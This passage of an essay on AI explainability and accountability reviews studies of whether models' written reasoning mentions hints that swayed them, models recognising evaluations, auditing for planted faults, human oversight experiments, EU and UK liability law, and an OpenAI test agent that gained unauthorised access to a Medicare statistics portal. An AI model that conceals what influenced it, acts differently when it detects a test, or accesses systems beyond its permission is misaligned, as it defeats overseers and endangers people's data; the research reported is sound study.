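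In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether a model's stated reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes their method. They asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint that pointed to a particular answer, such as the user's supposed opinion or a tag in the file's metadata. If the model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had evidently influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. When the researchers trained models with rewards for using the hints, the models used them more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

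Those two models are now old, and newer ones vary widely. Young put 498 questions to 12 models with freely available weights, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, or about 29% of the runs that included one. In those cases, the rate at which a model's reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method predicted this rate better than model size did.

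Even the best of these models failed to mention the hint in one case in ten, and the rate varied widely with the kind of hint. Across all the models, the reasoning acknowledged hints based on consistency 35.5% of the time and hints that appealed to the wish to please 53.9% of the time. A keyword search found some acknowledgment in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the influence and then suppress it. A more mundane explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most things. Either way, an official who read only the answer would usually not learn about the hint.

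The exact rates are somewhat uncertain because they depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young found that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) make a more basic objection in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* Reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, since no short text can record everything that happens in a large network. They took reasoning that had failed the hint test and replaced all of it with three dots. This changed the model's answer more than 20% of the time in many settings, and 60% of the time in one, so the reasoning had been contributing to the answer. They also showed that reasoning can carry part of a hint's influence without mentioning the hint.

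Zaman and Srivastava then drew many samples of reasoning for the same question. When the hint was attributed to a Stanford professor, one small model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, while the two other small models stayed below 50%. Extra attempts hardly helped when the hint was in metadata or visual marks. Zaman and Srivastava take the increase they did find as a sign that models leave out hints largely because their written reasoning is incomplete.

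The 90% figure is less reassuring for a person who receives only one explanation. If a model mentions a hint 13% of the time, independently on each attempt, it has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.87¹⁶) of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, but a single explanation would omit it 87% of the time.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that omission doesn't prove the rest of the reasoning false, but an incomplete explanation can be just as bad for accountability as a false one. Suppose a tax agent writes in its reasoning that a family's declared income "looks low for a household like this", and that impression comes from the postcode. The sentence may be a real step towards flagging the family, and it would pass the test with the three dots, but the taxpayer still would not learn that her address had counted against her.

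Written reasoning may also become less useful as models improve. If a model can't solve a problem without writing out the steps, some of its reasoning has to appear in the text, where a reader can follow it. If it can solve the problem without writing, that reasoning need not appear. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, measured two warning signs: how well models solve problems without written reasoning, and how far they can control what their written reasoning contains. Models that predict text better tend to do better without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase their control over it. Wang and colleagues call these measures imperfect but expect written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models grow more intelligent.

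The newest models fit that forecast. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. An organisation that relies on written reasoning to explain its decisions may therefore have to check that reasoning again with each new model.

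### What the four views can make of this

Umbrello and van de Poel's definition rules out the tax office using a large language model to select returns, because nobody understands the model's inner workings well enough. The definition could allow a readable model of the kind Rudin recommends. Baum, Mantel and colleagues require only the few pieces of information that a recommendation actually relied on. Present tools can sometimes supply these, but the hint tests show that a model's own account often leaves out the piece that mattered.

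People who care mainly about control by human reasons may be less troubled, because they need to know only what a system responds to, and the invented test with pairs of returns could show that. Critics such as Robbins and London would judge many systems by results. Both positions assume that a system will behave in use as it does in tests, but recent evidence casts doubt on this.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 had recognised a test without mentioning it. They translated activations from 50 random points in each transcript and counted the transcript if any translation referred to an evaluation. According to Anthropic, this happened on 26% of the problems in a well-known coding test and in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The rate generally fell when the researchers rewrote the tests to look more realistic.

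The measure is rough. In a test that tempted the model to commit blackmail, it picked up fewer signs that the model recognised the test than appeared in the model's written reasoning. A model that recognises a test also may not behave differently because of it. But a tax office whose agent can tell invented returns from real ones can't be sure that its 400 pairs measured anything useful. It could look inside the agent for signs of recognition, or run its checks on real returns, where the agent would have no invented data to recognise. The critics would prefer real returns, and they have a good case wherever someone can find out afterwards whether a decision was right.

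Kroll holds owners to account for their choices, and he can accept all of this evidence without giving up that position. But the evidence changes what counts as a good answer from the owners, because an office that presented the agent's written reasoning as its own grounds for an inquiry would often mislead the taxpayer.

A contest between auditors could settle part of the disagreement. Researchers would train several versions of a tax agent, some of them with a hidden fault, such as a reliance on postcodes that disappears when the returns look invented. One team of auditors could only feed the agent returns and look at its decisions. A second could also read its written reasoning, and a third could also use tools that read its activations. With equal time and money, each team would predict how the agent would treat a thousand unseen real returns, and would lose points for reporting a fault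 in an agent that had none. To meet Li and colleagues' objection, the third team would have to beat a language model that had read the same transcripts without the activations, and the team's translator could not be a copy of an agent that had learned the fault.

If the third team predicted failures that the others missed, people who insist on intelligibility would have shown that it protects taxpayers in a way that testing does not. If the first team did just as well, the critics would have the better case for relying on tests. Neither result would settle Coeckelbergh's view that officials owe a taxpayer reasons regardless of the consequences.

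Anthropic's auditing experiment is the nearest thing so far, and its results are mixed. The translations helped agents that could not see the training data, although those agents still failed at least 85% of the time. The early training data contained invented documents about the flaws, which the researchers had planted. When the agents could search that data, searching worked well by itself and the translations added nothing, so for that fault a good record of the training data was more useful than looking inside the model.

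## Do explanations help the people who must answer for a system?

Auditors can spend weeks on a system, but the person who has to answer for one of its decisions often has only a few minutes to look at a single case. Advocates of explicability assume that an explanation helps this person in two ways. It should let them judge the system's output and correct it when it is wrong. If harm still occurs, it should help establish who is responsible. Both assumptions are about how people behave, so researchers can test them by experiment.

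### Catching a model's mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model multiplied facts about each apartment by fixed numbers and added up the results. Some people saw only the price it produced, while others also saw the calculation. One version of the model used two facts and another used eight, but both produced the same rounded prices for nearly every apartment.

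People who saw the two-fact calculation predicted the model's prices better than anyone else, so in that sense they understood it, but they did not make better use of it. On ordinary apartments, they would have done better on average by accepting the model's price, yet they strayed from it as much as people who saw only the output of the eight-fact model did from theirs.

The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced this apartment $700,000 higher than it would have with one bathroom. People who could see the $350,000 figure on the screen corrected the price less than people who couldn't. The same thing happened when the researchers divided all the prices by ten to match typical American homes.

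Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment, and their last two experiments fit this explanation. In one, people priced every apartment before they saw the model, and those who then saw the calculation corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the other, a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual. The difference between the two groups nearly disappeared, but seeing the calculation still gave people no advantage.

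The apartment experiments tested whether members of the public, handling one case after another, would notice that a model had gone wrong. An auditor can study one of Rudin's interpretable models for a month before anyone uses it, so the results count less against such models than they might seem to.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 American hospital clinicians. They saw descriptions and X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and estimated how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or a chronic lung disease. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. A standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points if the clinicians also saw explanations. A systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 points with explanations.

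The difference of about two points between those last figures could be due to chance. The data are compatible with an effect anywhere from almost 3 points worse to 7 points better, so they don't prove that explanations were useless, but the explanations clearly did not undo the damage. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, some of them revealed the bias by showing that the model was using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

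In the husky study, by contrast, most students noticed the snow once they saw explanations. But the researchers had asked them whether they trusted the program, and snow is obviously irrelevant to whether an animal is a wolf. Jabbour's clinicians were diagnosing a patient, and they had to notice a mark over a bone and conclude from it that the model was wrong about the lungs.

### Whether later studies agree

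More recent research mostly agrees with these findings. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles about people who classified things with an AI's help. Explanations improved their performance by 0.09 standard deviations compared with AI advice alone, which is a very small effect. If half the people without explanations reached a certain score, about 54% of those with explanations would reach it. In the most careful studies the gain was only 0.05, which could be due to chance, while in the least careful ones it was 0.28. No type of explanation was clearly better than the others.

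*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. In the study, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases. Some worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4, now an old language model, in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who received a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

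It is less clear that the reasoning helped them judge the advice. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it didn't, so some of the 7.2-point advantage, which is about one and a half cases, may have come from better advice. The advantage remained after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right, but it was no longer statistically significant when they looked only at cases that GPT-4 got right in all three forms or wrong in all three.

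When both the diagnosis and its justification were wrong, radiologists who saw the reasoning accepted the diagnosis 30.4% of the time, compared with 30.6% for those who saw little or no explanation. The evidence is limited, with only four or five wrong diagnoses per group, but it doesn't suggest that the reasoning helped radiologists catch errors. Those who received the list of five diagnoses did worse, accepting a wrong first suggestion between 63% and 80% of the time, depending on whether the justification was sound.

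*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports a more favourable pattern in 420 papers on generative AI. AI improved people's performance more in experiments where it gave an explanation. But those experiments may also have differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems, and Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the comparison does not show that the explanations caused the difference. They also used AI agents to find and read the papers, and checked only small samples by hand.

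They also found that people did better with AI than alone. But in experiments that tested the AI by itself as well, people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. So when the AI is better than the person, having the person review its decisions may make them less accurate.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, mentions an exception: an experiment in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. But *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, another review, finds that clinicians often could not tell correct recommendations from wrong ones, and that explanations had mixed effects.

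In the experiments with apartments, X-rays and scans, people judged one output at a time. An official who supervises an AI agent may have to oversee hundreds of steps on a single tax file. Explaining every step in full would give the official far more to read than eight numbers about an apartment. It might overwhelm them in the same way, but this would need to be tested on agents.

### Where explanations send the blame

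Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* that post hoc explanations may make it harder to decide who was responsible after harm occurs. On one philosophical account, we blame people for the reasons they acted on. Software that presents reasons for its decisions may therefore look like something we can blame, which draws attention away from the people who built it.

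Explanations may also shift blame to the people a decision affects. A common kind of explanation tells them what would have changed the outcome. For example, the tax office might tell a taxpayer that the network would not have flagged her return without the exemption she claimed. This makes it sound as if she could have avoided the inquiry, although she was entitled to the exemption and could not have known that it would count against her. Developers choose what an explanation contains, so they could deliberately create this impression to escape responsibility. Lima and colleagues mention the software's users only briefly, as people who may absorb some of the developers' responsibility because they are closer to the harm.

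Three of the researchers, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, later tested part of this argument in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023). They told 209 Americans about a firm whose AI system had rejected a job applicant. The system either gave no explanation, cited the applicant's lack of experience, or cited the fact that she was a woman. Participants then rated how much blame the system, its developer and the firm deserved. The explanation about experience made no detectable difference to any rating. The sexist explanation increased blame for the developer and the firm, but not for the system.

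In a second experiment, 406 people considered a story about hospital software that gave low priority to a woman with heart attack symptoms. How much they blamed the developer depended mainly on whether the software had cited her sex. How much they blamed the hospital depended more on whether she died, although its decision to use the software was the same in both versions of the story.

An explanation therefore did not make people blame the machine more, as Lima and colleagues had feared. It made them blame the responsible humans more, as defenders of explicability would hope, only when it revealed something bad. Real software is unlikely to give being a woman as the reason for rejecting someone. It might cite her postcode or a gap in her career, and readers might not recognise either as discrimination. The job experiment could also have missed a small effect, because the researchers had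 planned it to detect medium-sized ones. Participants did not rate how much Taylor herself was to blame, so the experiment did not test the argument about people affected by decisions.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish's "moral crumple zone" is named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her version, the nearest operator takes the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

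One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but the operators thought it had closed because of a light in the control room. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve. Early accounts stressed errors by the operators, although the control room's design had misled them.

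Even a faithful explanation, of the kind that Baum, Mantel and colleagues want for Herbert, the human resources manager, can leave someone in a crumple zone, blamed for a failure they had little control over. In Jabbour's study, half of the clinicians were shown explanations, and they still did much worse with the biased model. If a real patient had died, the hospital could have argued that the explanation was a warning that the doctor ignored.

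The explanation would then have taken away the doctor's excuse without giving her much ability to catch the error. Whether it is fair to blame her depends on what a competent colleague would have noticed in the time available. Jabbour's results suggest that many would have missed it too. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' rule that responsibility should not exceed ability would protect her, but only if someone first measures what doctors can do with such explanations.

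### Jurors and the doctor who disagrees

Several research groups have asked people to judge doctors who used AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 members of the public, who acted as jurors in invented malpractice cases. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain. The verdicts depended on what the jurors read about the AI:

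| What jurors read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and jurors learned how often its negative results are wrong | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

Some of the increase in the last row is reasonable, because the AI's finding is evidence that the bleed was visible, and the radiologist had a warning. But jurors also need to know how often such warnings are false. If only one warning in five turned out to be a bleed, a radiologist who dismissed one would usually be right. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, suspects that people often assume AI gets everything right.

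The results only partly support the idea of a crumple zone. When the AI made the same mistake as the radiologist, jurors did not blame the radiologist more than they did without AI. But they judged only the radiologist, so the experiment could not show how much they would have blamed the software's maker.

Other experiments concern treatment. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's advice and harmed a patient. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 2,808 people in the United States and Germany. The participants included 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts instead of juries. In the story, an AI system recommends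 either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a different one for a woman with ovarian cancer. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

The Americans rated a doctor who gave the standard dose 5.45 if the AI had recommended it and 5.03 if it had recommended the other dose. They rated a doctor who gave the non-standard dose 5.16 with the AI's support and 4.74 against its advice. The AI's agreement therefore raised the rating by a modest 0.42 points for either dose. German doctors also rated a colleague lower for rejecting standard advice (5.31) than for accepting it (6.03). German laypeople gave the AI's support less weight, and for the non-standard dose it made almost no difference to their ratings.

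These results give doctors a reason to agree with software whether or not it is right. Grayson Baird, who worked with Bernstein on the radiology experiments, says that for radiologists "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high", and that patients then undergo follow-up tests they may not need. An explanation that exposes an error must therefore both convince the doctor and give her enough confidence to take the risk of overruling the AI.

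The order of work can reduce that risk. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports an experiment in which 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had found. When the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, nearly 75% of jurors found that he had failed in his duty. When he had looked once before the flag and once after it, 53% did. He missed the bleed in both cases, so the jurors were giving him credit for the procedure. That credit is deserved if a first look without AI helps radiologists catch errors, but otherwise the second look mainly protects the hospital.

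### What invented cases can show

These experiments isolate causes well because researchers randomly assign people to versions of a story that differ in one detail. Any difference in the verdicts must then come from that detail or from chance. Researchers would find it hard to isolate causes in real lawsuits, since most malpractice cases settle out of court and those that reach trial take years.

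But the stories leave out much of what happens when someone has to answer for a decision. Jurors hear competing experts, follow a judge's instructions and argue with one another, whereas Tacconelli and colleagues' participants read one short account online and gave a rating. The story also assumed that the treatment had caused harm, and it either assumed that the hospital had been right to adopt the software or left that question out. In a real inquiry, the hospital's decision might matter most.

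Participants in the experiments also reached their verdicts without being able to question the radiologist or the hospital, although Novelli and colleagues treat such questioning as a condition of accountability. The verdicts show which facts are likely to influence blame, but not who would end up paying or whether that person would deserve to.

### Relying on a human to catch errors

In 2022, Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, published a review of 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He found two main flaws: people usually cannot provide the oversight the policies expect, and the policies make flawed algorithms look safe enough to adopt. Agencies and software companies can then blame the human overseer when something goes wrong, which creates a moral crumple zone.

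Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to show that the algorithm suits the decision and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would have a chance to review the agency's reasons. The experiments on explanations support his first criticism, at least where oversight means catching errors in single cases. They do not show that human involvement is useless, since a tax official who is poor at spotting which flags are wrong can still listen to a taxpayer and reopen her case.

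Explanations have helped more when people were also told whether their decisions were right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 74 older studies, most of which never gave participants this feedback. People and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone when people got explanations without feedback, and about 0.3 better when they got both.

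That second figure is uncertain, because it rests on only 24 results and the true effect could be zero. None of the studies varied feedback at random, so some other difference between them may account for the result. But it makes sense that people need feedback to learn when an explanation is a sign that the model is wrong. A clinician who had seen several diagnoses turn out wrong after the model marked a bone might start to distrust those marks.

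Explanations may also help more when people receive them before the work begins. In two experiments in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, experts could delegate prediction tasks to an AI. Those who first received an explanation of its general logic became better at judging their own ability, which improved their decisions about what to delegate. Vaccaro and colleagues also found larger gains where people and AI handled different parts of a task, though this too is only a correlation. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports that a simple warning about possible errors reduces the bias people pick up from an AI system.

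The tax office could combine several of these ideas by having a clerk write down whether a return looks suspicious before he sees the network's flag and its explanation, then telling him later how the inquiry turned out. The office would also have to investigate a random sample of the flags he dismissed, or he would never find out whether he was right to dismiss them.

To meet Green's demand for evidence, the office could also slip in 100 flags it knew to be wrong and count how many the clerks caught. If they caught only ten, the office could not honestly call their review a safeguard, and it would be unfair to blame a clerk for missing a similar error in a real case.

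## Can an accountable party always be named?

When a tax office wrongly opens an inquiry, the clerk who signed the letter is easy to blame. The law can protect him by deciding in advance who must answer for an AI system. The EU's AI Act gives duties to the organisations that make and use AI, product liability law makes manufacturers pay for injuries, and British financial regulators hold individual managers to account. These rules differ in how much they require the named party to understand about the system.

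### Providers and deployers

The AI Act divides most of its duties between two roles. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. The heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or rates people's credit.

Under Article 13, the provider must make a high-risk system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must give the provider's name and contact details, the system's accuracy and its known risks. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system understand its abilities and limits, notice when they rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and assign oversight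 to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Articles 14 and 26 together come close to part (a) of the tracing condition, which requires someone who understands what the system can do. They require the overseer to know the system's abilities and limits, so a well-trained overseer could satisfy them even if nobody could explain the system's inner workings. But they do not make the overseer answerable for the outcome. The provider and the deployer, which are usually organisations, answer to the regulator.

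The Act also tries to stop companies from avoiding responsibility by fitting neither of the two roles. Suppose a hospital turns a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for deciding which emergency patients to treat first. Emergency triage is on the high-risk list, so under Article 25 the hospital becomes a provider, with all of a provider's duties. The hospital is then the accountable party, but it may know far less about the model than the company that trained it, and it has to acquire that knowledge.

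Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system and the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. April, the rejected job applicant, could use this right even though Herbert made the final choice. But Herbert might reply that the system ranked her fortieth and he interviewed only the top ten, which describes the system's role accurately but tells her very little.

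The honest taxpayer may not have this right. According to a recital, which guides the Act's interpretation, systems meant for tax authorities' administrative proceedings should not count as high-risk law enforcement systems. A network that selects returns for ordinary inquiries would therefore probably fall outside the high-risk duties, and so outside Article 86.

### When the duties begin

Most of these duties do not apply yet. According to the law firm Cooley, the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk duties due to start six days later. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products (Data Protection Report, 2026). The delay is meant to give a standards committee time to work out how providers can comply. In *A Frozen Clock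 and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says the EU has only given itself more time.

It is less clear whether the delay covers Article 86, which gives the right to an explanation. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the delay as covering most of the high-risk duties in Chapter III, which contains Articles 13, 14 and 26. Article 86 is in another chapter, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) points out that the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 did not change. On a plain reading, the right to an explanation already applies. A deployer could object that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules take effect. If the plain reading is right, deployers will have to explain these systems for 16 months before anyone has to design them to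 be interpretable.

### What an explanation has to contain

People in the EU already have a similar right under data protection law. When a fully automated decision significantly affects them, they can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit assessment found that she could not afford it.

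The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data to reach that result. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much changes in her personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much she may see.

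The duty to explain fell on Dun & Bradstreet, although it was the phone company that turned the customer away. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court had ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on that score. This puts the duty on the firm best placed to know how it arrived at the score.

But the firm may not need to know much. In the one-unit tax network, a taxpayer with an exemption (2 points) and an earlier suspicion (3 points) scores 5, just above the threshold of 4. Removing either fact would bring her score below 4, and the network would not flag her. The office can discover this by changing the return and running the network again, even if nobody there understands how it works.

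The office could also choose which of the two facts to tell her. If it mentions only the exemption, it may shift the blame to her, as Lima and colleagues warned. If it mentions only the suspicion, the inquiry seems to follow from the office's own earlier judgment. Both statements are true, but she needs both to understand why she received a letter. The Court's insistence on the principles actually applied is a good reason to require both. By the same standard, the office should not send her a language model's account of its own reasoning without checking that account, because such accounts often omit what influenced the model.

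The taxpayer's right to an explanation under data protection law covers only fully automated decisions. She can therefore lose it when a human is added to the process, if a clerk at the tax office really makes the decision and treats the flag as one consideration among several. National law may also restrict the right in tax matters.

### Paying without fault or understanding

Other laws assign liability without requiring any understanding of the system. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer did anything wrong.

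Suppose a man with a bad hip falls because his care robot recommended the wrong exercise. In an ordinary negligence claim, the robot's opacity would hurt his case, since he could not show what its makers had done wrong. Under the directive, opacity mostly hurts the manufacturer instead. If the manufacturer fails to hand over relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court presumes that the robot was defective. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the man only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to his fall, is likely. The manufacturer then has to prove otherwise, so it has a financial reason to build a robot whose behaviour it can explain.

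The directive also tries to ensure that he has someone to sue. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, he can claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative or, if there is neither, against the company that stored and shipped the robot. If none of these can be identified, a shop that sold the robot becomes liable unless it names one of them, or its own supplier, within a month.

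A version of Matthias's responsibility gap remains in one of the defences. Courts must take into account a product's ability to keep learning after sale, so the maker of an adaptive lift cannot simply say that the lift changed its own settings. But a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Countries may limit this defence for certain kinds of product.

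The directive covers only some kinds of harm, mainly death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It does not cover discrimination or financial loss alone. The executive stranded on the 34th floor could not claim for his meeting, April could not claim for the job, and the taxpayer could claim for her savings only if the ordeal had made her ill. A manufacturer that pays does not have to explain itself to the person it injured, and its insurer may settle the claim before anyone finds out why the robot selected that exercise.

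### Naming a person

The AI Act and the directive mostly name organisations, while British financial regulation also names individuals. After the banking crisis, a parliamentary commission complained in 2013 that top bankers had avoided accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016 and later spread to most of the financial sector.

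Each senior manager needs a regulator's approval and has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can act against the manager, but it must prove that the manager failed to take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take. Whichever manager is responsible for the firm's technology, or for the part of the business that uses AI, is also responsible for the AI.

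A case about ordinary software shows how this works. In April 2018 TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved their records to a new platform, and many of them could not use their accounts. Five years later the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not making sure that the bank got enough evidence that its main supplier was ready. He was at fault because he should have asked more questions, though nobody expected him to have read the supplier's code. The owner of the tax software firm, who never asked how his network worked, was at fault for the same reason.

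Naming a manager who has real authority over the network is much fairer than appointing a director of responsible AI who has no power over it. The manager's written responsibilities should match that authority, and a manager who took reasonable steps has a defence. If an AI system does harm anyway, the firm can owe compensation even if no individual is to blame.

The British regime and the AI Act address different parts of the tracing condition. A manager who has signed a statement of responsibilities almost certainly knows that others will hold them to account, and so meets part (b), while the Act's overseer comes close to meeting part (a). But one person has to meet both. A tax office could arrange this by giving the head of investigations written responsibility for the network, along with the training and test results that an overseer would need.

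### AI agents that work across companies

These laws work best when people can look up who made a system and who is using it. That is harder with an AI agent that works through several companies' services. Suppose a taxpayer asks an agent to file her return. One company trained the underlying model, another built the agent, and a third hosts it. The agent logs in to her bank and an accounting service, then hands part of the job to a second agent, which claims an exemption she is not entitled to. If the agents used her password, the tax office will record that she made the claim herself.

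One proposed remedy is to give each agent an identifier that other services can check, with credentials that expire, allow only certain actions and cannot be passed on by the agent. The OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for logging in to websites, argues that an agent should openly act on a user's behalf instead of posing as the user, an arrangement called delegated authority. The tax office would see which agent was calling, who had sent it and what she had allowed it to do. If she had authorised the agent to fill in the return but not to submit it, the office's website could refuse the submission.

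OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its requests cryptographically, so websites can check where they came from. China's internet regulator has called for a central platform where people could look up an agent's developer and capabilities. Agents that create short-lived copies of themselves for small tasks are harder to track, since giving each copy a lasting identity may be impractical.

Even a perfect identifier only identifies software. A car's number plate leads to its owner because a register connects the two, and an agent's identifier would need a similar link to a person or organisation that accepts the duty to answer. For the taxpayer's return, somebody would also have to decide which of the three companies should have that duty. If the second agent exceeded what she had allowed, its developer looks like the best candidate. If it did what she had asked and her request was mistaken,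 she may have to answer for the claim herself.

Identifiers also need logs behind them. After a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, researchers and officials from 13 countries contributed to principles for AI agents that distinguish auditability from legibility. An agent is auditable if authorised people can reconstruct and verify what it decided and did. It is legible if the people who use it, oversee it or are affected by it can understand how it reached its decisions, including its plan and its choice of tools.

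A log of 4,000 entries would be auditable if it showed, for example, that the second agent claimed the exemption at 9.14, just after opening a particular receipt. It would become legible once somebody could tell the taxpayer that the agent had mistaken her spare room for business premises. Auditability is thus close to what engineers call traceability, and legibility is intelligibility applied to a long series of actions. An auditable log can often identify the company that should answer, but the log must also be legible for that company to give a useful explanation. When several companies' agents work together, the Singapore principles leave it to the coordinator to keep the logs coherent. That is sensible if one company coordinates the work, but agents that simply meet on a website may have no coordinator.

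Some researchers want agents to take part in accountability themselves. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, ask how software could account for its conduct and demand that others account for theirs. They borrow a three-phase model of accountability in which one party provides information and the other asks questions, then passes judgment. An agent could do a lot in the first two phases, for example by telling the taxpayer which receipt it relied on and answering her questions about it.

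The third phase is harder. Cranefield and Oren suggest that a rational agent would put more effort into tasks it had to account for, to avoid sanctions. That might make the agent more careful, but it would not pay her penalty. Cranefield and Oren list four remedies that may follow a failure: correcting the error, punishing those responsible, compensating the victim and guaranteeing that the failure won't happen again. The agent could correct the return, but she would need a person or a company for most of the rest.

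### The Medicare portal

The same three phases help in judging how OpenAI answered for one of its agents. In June 2026 the company was training and testing an experimental model it did not intend to release. According to the company's statement, quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), one task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figure and gained unauthorised access to a portal for statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that anyone's medical records were accessed.

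Much of the timeline comes from documents released to parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) summarises:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
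| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |
| 28 September | OpenAI apologises publicly | 101 |
| 6 October | An OpenAI executive answers questions from a parliamentary committee | 109 |

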